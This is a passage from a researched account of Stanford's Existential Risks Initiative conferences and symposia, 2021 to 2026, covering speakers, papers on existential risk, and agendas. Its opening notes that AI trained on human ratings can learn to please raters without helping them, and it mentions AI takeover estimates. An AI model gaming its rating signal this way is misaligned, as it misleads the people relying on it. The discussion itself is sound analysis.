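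Companies have since trained chatbots such as ChatGPT partly on people's ratings of their answers. This is close to Russell's idea that machines should learn from people what people want. But the usual method turns the ratings into a score and trains the system to maximise it, which brings back much of the original problem, because a system can learn to please the raters without helping them.

Ord's argument, as outlined in NTI's *Toby Ord on "The Precipice"*, starts with the first nuclear test in 1945, which began a period in which humans had the technical means to cause their own extinction for the first time in their 200,000-year history. Before that, only natural dangers such as asteroids could have wiped them out, and the length of human history suggests that these are rare. If natural extinction had a 1 per cent chance each century, the odds of surviving 2,000 centuries would be about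 one in 500 million.

The new dangers have no such record. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the total risk over the next century at about one in six, mostly from AI and engineered pandemics, with nuclear war at about one in 1,000. If the total risk stayed at one in six every century, humanity would have about a 16 per cent chance of lasting another thousand years. Ord concluded that people must reduce the risk soon and keep it low.

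His case for low natural risk is much firmer than his figures for human-made risk, which are judgements. That case still has a weakness, because only a species that has survived can look back at its record, so the record may make survival look easier than it was. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the risk being as high as one in six. At one in 50 per century, humanity would still have less than an even chance of lasting 4,000 years.

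In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), Ord returned to the subject because events had upended some of his key assumptions. By then, existential risk had also become an explicit concern of world politics. The expiry of New START in February 2026 has since affected nuclear risk directly. Gottemoeller had negotiated the treaty, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons.

SERI advertised Esvelt only for the panel on teaching, but by late 2021 he was arguing publicly that some research meant to prevent pandemics makes them more likely. Scientists collect animal viruses and test which ones could spread among humans. If they find a dangerous one and publish its genome, others can try to build it. The rebuilt poxvirus that Luby's students read about shows that this is plausible. An attacker could also release a virus in several places at once, unlike a natural outbreak, which usually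 begins in one.

The opposing argument is that early warning could help scientists prepare vaccines and monitor the right animals. Its strength depends largely on how useful the warning is before anyone has fallen ill, since researchers can't test whether a vaccine protects people from a disease that nobody has. Policy has since moved somewhat towards Esvelt's position. In 2023 the US Agency for International Development ended DEEP VZN, a programme to find unknown animal viruses.

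Two weeks after the conference, Christiano took questions online in his *AMA*, where he explained that he had left the AI company OpenAI largely to work on more theoretical problems in alignment. According to an AI-generated abstract of Christiano (2021), he considered it unlikely that AI would bring humanity to a point of no return within five years. Those five years ended in April 2026 without an AI takeover, though people might not recognise a point of no return when they passed it. Tallinn also discussed existential risk at length that spring, on a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded.

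### Who was on the list

Five of the 15 advertised speakers for 2021 worked for effective altruist organisations or funded the field: Cotra, Winter, Islam, Cargill and Tallinn. Ord and Greaves were Oxford academics with close ties to the movement. Russell, Christiano and Toner specialised in AI, and Open Philanthropy had given $55 million to set up Toner's centre. Esvelt, Kagan, Luby and Brest came from biology, philosophy, medicine and law. Only Gottemoeller was there mainly for her career in government. The conference website listed other speakers too, so the proportions for the full line-up may have been different. Only four speakers are known for 2022, too few for a similar breakdown.

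This mix was useful for students who wanted to work on existential risk. In one weekend they could question a careers adviser, two grant-makers and a former NATO official, none of whom they would easily meet otherwise. But Cotra's employer and Tallinn both funded SERI, and someone hoping for a grant has little reason to challenge a possible funder in public.

None of the named speakers for either year was a climate scientist, although climate change was one of SERI's four subjects, and none was advertised as a serving government official. The 2021 event had attendees from more than 50 countries, but Winter's university in Mexico was the only one on that year's list outside the United States and Britain.

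SERI also didn't advertise a session on whether the field's assumptions were right. Between the two conferences, Cremer and Kemp argued in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that existing ways of studying existential risk were not yet fit for purpose and might even increase harm. They wanted the field to make room for different values and to consider the dangers of exceptional measures against catastrophe. A panel on how to teach longtermism, with no advertised opponent of it, can be criticised for not making room for different values. A careers event doesn't always have to debate its foundations, but SERI had also promised to bring together the academic community, and academics would expect that debate. The 2023 conference gave more attention to diverse perspectives, according to CISAC's *Navigating the Complexities of Existential Risk*.

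## The campus conferences and symposia from 2023 to 2026

SERI held its third annual conference on the Stanford campus and online from 20 to 22 April 2023. The conference was more academic than the previous two, and SERI issued a call for papers, *Third Annual Stanford Existential Risks Conference, April 20-22, 2023*. SERI co-sponsored the event with CISAC and the university's Science, Technology and Society programme. Entry was free, but space was limited, and SERI gave some preference for campus places to people who had worked on several risks. It did not pay for travel or sponsor visas.

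The theme was how one catastrophe can amplify or weaken another. In CISAC's account of the conference, Luby gave the example of trade, which more than eight billion people depend on to stay healthy and which depends on trust. A disaster that destroyed that trust could cause deadly shortages of energy, water and food. Such connections can also change the chance that two disasters both happen. If two disasters each have a 1 per cent chance of happening in a given decade and are independent, the chance of both is one in 10,000. If the first instead raises the chance of the second to 50 per cent, the chance of both is one in 200.

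SERI announced five keynote speakers, including its own directors, Luby and Edwards. The others were Joan Rohlfing, president of the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative; Luke Kemp, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, who studied how past civilisations collapsed; and Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins who was to speak online. Deudney had written *Dark Skies*, a book critical of plans to expand into space. Kemp had co-written *Democratising Risk*, so SERI was now giving prominence to the kind of challenge its 2021 programme seemed to lack.

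SERI expected more than 40 other speakers and panellists. The proceedings, published that September as SERI's *Intersections, Reinforcements, Cascades*, contain 19 papers, an introduction and a conclusion. Edwards is the only keynote speaker with a paper among them. The papers are in Stanford's online repository. Trond Arne Undheim, a research scholar at SERI, interviewed four of the participants on his podcast, Futurized.

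### Four papers from 2023

Elizabeth Seger, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, defined "epistemic security" in *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?* (2023) as the resilience of a society's systems of knowledge to interference, such as hostile influence campaigns or the loss of trust in experts. Its three features are the accessibility of information, the safety of the information environment and the sensitivity of recipients. A society can fail on any of them. For example, a flood warning doesn't help people who never receive it, can't pick it out from many false ones, or no longer believe the agency that issued it.

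Seger argued that the level of epistemic security a society needs to handle its crises is rising, so a society can fall below it even if its people are no worse informed than before. In *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (2026), Seger later imagined a financial panic in Britain, with banking apps failing and deepfakes spreading while the Treasury held emergency talks. Accurate information is especially important in such a panic because a bank run grows as more people believe it is happening.

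Undheim called epistemic security a "fix all" strategy that would help against any calamity. That is a good reason to work on it, but makes the benefit hard to measure. Ranking it above vaccines or arms control would require an estimate of how much it would reduce each risk.

Edwards expected AI and social media to damage climate policy in particular, by amplifying denial and misdirection. In *Is Climate Change Ungovernable?*, Edwards (2023) argued that climate change could threaten civilisation within two or three centuries if the planet crosses various tipping points and warms as much in response to carbon dioxide as the UN climate panel's higher estimates suggest. On those estimates, countries' pledges under the Paris Agreement would be too small even if every country kept them. He doubted that they would, because governments can always reverse a policy and had already made major reversals.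 He also thought the focus on international agreements hid how many levels of government have to act. He found some hope in renewable energy, but concluded that current climate governance would probably fail to prevent catastrophic warming.

Events have supported his point about reversals. The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. His conclusion is less secure, because if catastrophe requires the climate to respond as strongly as the high estimates suggest, it can't be more likely than that response, however badly governments behave. Edwards wrote about the subject again in a law journal in 2024, emphasising weak coordination between levels of government.

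*Anthropocene under dark skies*, by Florian Jehn of the non-profit Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), examines whether protecting the environment always makes humanity safer, using nuclear war as a test case. Jehn went through the planetary boundaries, which are proposed limits on human interference with the Earth's systems, and asked how crossing each one would affect the survivors.

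An all-out war might put about 150 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere in a week or less, compared with 4 to 22 million tonnes from all sources in a normal year. The soot would block sunlight, possibly for up to ten years, and cool the planet by about 9°C at the worst point. Harvests would collapse over much of the world.

Farmers in many countries use too much nitrogen fertiliser, which creates dead zones in the sea. About half of the fertiliser in use today is synthetic, and survivors would struggle to make or transport more of it. Surplus nitrogen already in the environment would help crops grow while survivors rebuilt production, so cutting nitrogen use today would leave them a smaller reserve. Limiting global warming has a similar drawback, because a cooler planet would fall to a lower temperature after the war. Warming would offset only part of the cooling. Jehn cited projections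 of 2.1 to 3.9°C of warming by 2100, and by simple subtraction, even 3.9°C would leave the world about 5°C colder than before industrialisation.

Jehn warned against treating this as a reason to care less about climate change. Farmers would have adapted their crops to the warmer climate, so sudden cold could still be catastrophic. A world damaged by warming would also probably be more likely to have a nuclear war. He also pointed out that greater fertiliser production would mean more in storage. This suggests that governments could stockpile fertiliser and still cut pollution, which would be better than leaving the surplus in soil and rivers.

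Biosphere integrity, which includes genetic diversity, came out best because protecting it helps people now and would make nature more resilient after a war, with no direct drawback. Even so, Jehn thought work aimed directly at existential risks was probably more cost-effective than trying to bring the planet back within its boundaries.

Émile Torres was concerned with people who would deliberately cause mass death. As Edwards summarised the argument in CISAC's account, Hitler, Stalin and Mao were responsible for the largest mass killings in history, but none of them wanted to end all human life. Others have gone further, such as Shoko Asahara, the leader of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, who hoped to provoke a nuclear war that only a faithful few would survive. Most people can't imagine wanting such a thing, but a few do, and dangerous technology or a talent for manipulation might let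 them act on it.

Asahara is an imperfect example of someone who wanted human extinction, since he expected survivors. His cult's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed fewer than 20 people, which suggests that the wish alone is not very dangerous. The risk depends heavily on how much skill and equipment mass killing requires. If one person in ten million wanted to kill everyone, there would be about 800 such people in the world, and they would be far more dangerous if they needed only a small laboratory instead of an army.

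The other papers ranged from aesthetics to AI fairness. Sofya Lebedeva looked at what makes biosecurity courses succeed and stressed fitting them to their audience, because scientists may otherwise think the subject irrelevant. R. Daniel Bressler and Jeff Alstott proposed an international panel on global catastrophic risks. *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yang and Sandberg, 2022) considered how research on group intelligence could help societies cope with catastrophe.

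### The case for a pluralist field

SERI deliberately sought this variety to broaden the basis of the field, according to Dan Zimmer, who wrote the introduction to the proceedings with Undheim and was cited in CISAC's account. In his history, each wave of interest in human extinction began with a different danger. One wave came in the early Cold War, and another in the 1980s with a new understanding of humanity's ties to the natural world. The present concern about AI began in the 1990s among futurists and transhumanists, who hope that technology will overcome human biological limits. The philosopher Nick Bostrom then broadened the idea of existential risk to cover humanity's possible post-biological successors, but critics thought these foundations too narrow.

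Zimmer's argument also concerned power. He wrote that attempts to save humankind in the twentieth century turned with disturbing ease into reasons for excluding, dispossessing or killing some humans. Preventing extinction will also require hard choices about who must sacrifice what, and if a small group of similar specialists makes them, it may confuse the end of its own way of life with the end of the world. Zimmer concluded that only a field with many perspectives could find its blind spots, and he saw serious disagreement as protection against groupthink.

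Cremer and Kemp had already listed several weaknesses in the field, including its definitions, risk-assessment tools and handling of uncertainty. SERI's own launch, which blurred the definition of global catastrophic risk, is a small example of the problem with definitions. A few months after the conference, Hobson and Corry (2023) objected in *Existential security* that scholars wanted to secure humanity against an ever wider range of things, including the spread of knowledge, for which they cited earlier work by Seger. Their most extreme example was Bostrom's "vulnerable world" hypothesis, the idea that some future technology could make civilisation's destruction almost certain unless governments gained far greater powers to prevent it. They feared that this thinking would lead to global surveillance. On Futurized (2024), Seger and Undheim discussed the possible harms of treating knowledge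 as a security matter.

Defenders of the older approach can reply that its main aim doesn't depend on one narrow philosophy. In *The Precipice*, Ord bases the case for protecting humanity on the future, the lives of people today and what people owe to earlier generations. Extinction would end every way of life, including those Zimmer wanted the field to hear from, so people who agree on little else can agree to prevent it. Bostrom was describing what a vulnerable world would require and did not recommend total surveillance now. Some of the field's questions, such as how quickly a virus spreads, have answers that don't depend on anyone's values, and a small group of specialists may be the right people to answer them.

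This reply is convincing about the aim but much less so about the means. Nearly everyone wants to avoid an engineered pandemic, but they may disagree about how much surveillance or secrecy to accept to prevent one. Specialists have no special authority over that choice. Their shared background can also affect estimates that rest on judgement, such as Ord's figure for AI. But pluralism doesn't settle such questions by itself. Experts can also disagree because the evidence is poor, and adding more views won't help much unless the field can test them.

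The 2023 conference covered a wide range of subjects and gave critics a chance to speak. It was less diverse geographically, at least among the keynote speakers, who all worked in the United States or Britain. Without help with travel or visas, many scholars from poorer countries could realistically attend only online.

### The 2024 conference and the 2025 symposium

Little is known about SERI's next two annual events. The 2024 conference evidently took place, since SERI's website has a page for its proceedings, but its theme, speakers and papers are unconfirmed.

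In 2025 SERI replaced the three-day format with a one-day symposium, scheduled for Friday 4 April from nine to five in Stanford's Bechtel Conference Center. It was free, with in-person places for the first 180 people to register, and SERI planned a live stream for everyone else. CISAC's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium 2025* advertised experts from across the San Francisco Bay Area on AI, climate change, biosecurity and nuclear threats. The theme was the risks that arise from interactions between global problems and the policies designed to reduce them. No programme or recording has been found, so it is unclear who spoke.

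### The 2026 symposium

The symposium of Friday 3 April 2026, "Emerging Technologies and Existential Risk", is better documented. In-person registration filled up in advance, but SERI also offered online registration and, if there was room, walk-in places. A full agenda survives, but no recording or report has been found, so the speakers' arguments on the day, including those in the AI and biodefence sessions, are unknown. The lengths below come from the agenda on CISAC's website, which differs by a few minutes from the one on SERI's.

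| Session | Minutes | Advertised speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging technology and existential risks | 30 | Stuart Russell (UC Berkeley) |
| The changing nature of WMD threats | 45 | Rose Gottemoeller (CISAC), Allison Berke (RAND), Lindsay Rand (UC Berkeley) |
| AI and geopolitics | 45 | Colin Kahl (Stanford), Barry Pavel (RAND) |
| Technology, energy and the environment | 30 | Mark Jacobson (Stanford) |
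| The politics and economics of biodefence | 30 | Ken Bernard (Hoover Institution) |
| Practical solutions to biodefence | 45 | Alessandro Zulli (SecureBio), Erik Malmstrom (SafeTraces), Darryl Angel (Blueprint Biosecurity) |
| Large-scale societal impacts of AI | 45 | Rob Reich and Florence G'sell (Stanford) |
| Public perception of strategic risks | 45 | Scott Sagan (CISAC), Brad Roberts (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory), Andrew Reddie (UC Berkeley) |

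Russell, whom SERI had also advertised for both virtual conferences, was to open the day. Six weeks earlier, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) had reported Russell's warning that the race between AI companies could risk human extinction. If anything, the comparison to Russian roulette is too mild, since a player normally risks only their own life.

The session on weapons of mass destruction (WMD) took place two months after the expiry of New START, the treaty Gottemoeller had negotiated. The next session, on AI and geopolitics, paired two national security specialists. One of them, Kahl, had been the Pentagon's head of policy under President Biden. Their subject is relevant to Russell's warning because a country that slows its AI development alone may lose its lead to a rival, while countries that race have less time to make their systems safe.

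Jacobson was the only speaker in the energy session. He is known for arguing that wind, water and solar power could meet all of the world's energy needs, which other energy researchers have disputed. A second speaker could have presented their objections. The session was the only one with energy or the environment in its title, and it took up 30 of the 315 minutes in the table.

Biodefence was allotted 75 minutes. Bernard, a former White House biodefence adviser, was to cover the politics and economics of the field before three speakers from organisations that work on practical defences. SecureBio looks for signs of new outbreaks in wastewater, SafeTraces tests how well buildings clear particles from the air, and Blueprint Biosecurity promotes protective equipment and ultraviolet light that can kill airborne germs. Many of these measures could work against a virus whether it came from an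 animal, a laboratory accident or an attacker. They are a sensible answer to Torres's worry because nobody can reliably identify everyone who might want to cause mass death.

The afternoon's AI session was about the technology's effects on society. Reich, a political scientist, had earlier taken part in a discussion of Russell's proposals for safer AI, and G'sell specialises in law and digital policy. The last panel was about public opinion on strategic risks. Sagan has studied when Americans would support the use of nuclear weapons, and Roberts worked on nuclear policy at the Pentagon. Luby and Joe Kumph, of the company Forkable, were scheduled to close the symposium.

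Students had just under an hour during the lunch break for their research posters and club tables. *2026 Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium*, an invitation on the EA Forum, described this as a chance to see student research "for the first time". The agenda doesn't list the poster titles. The break may have been the most useful part of the day for the students with posters, because they could discuss their work with specialists. The 45-minute panels, with two or three speakers each, would have left much less time for that.
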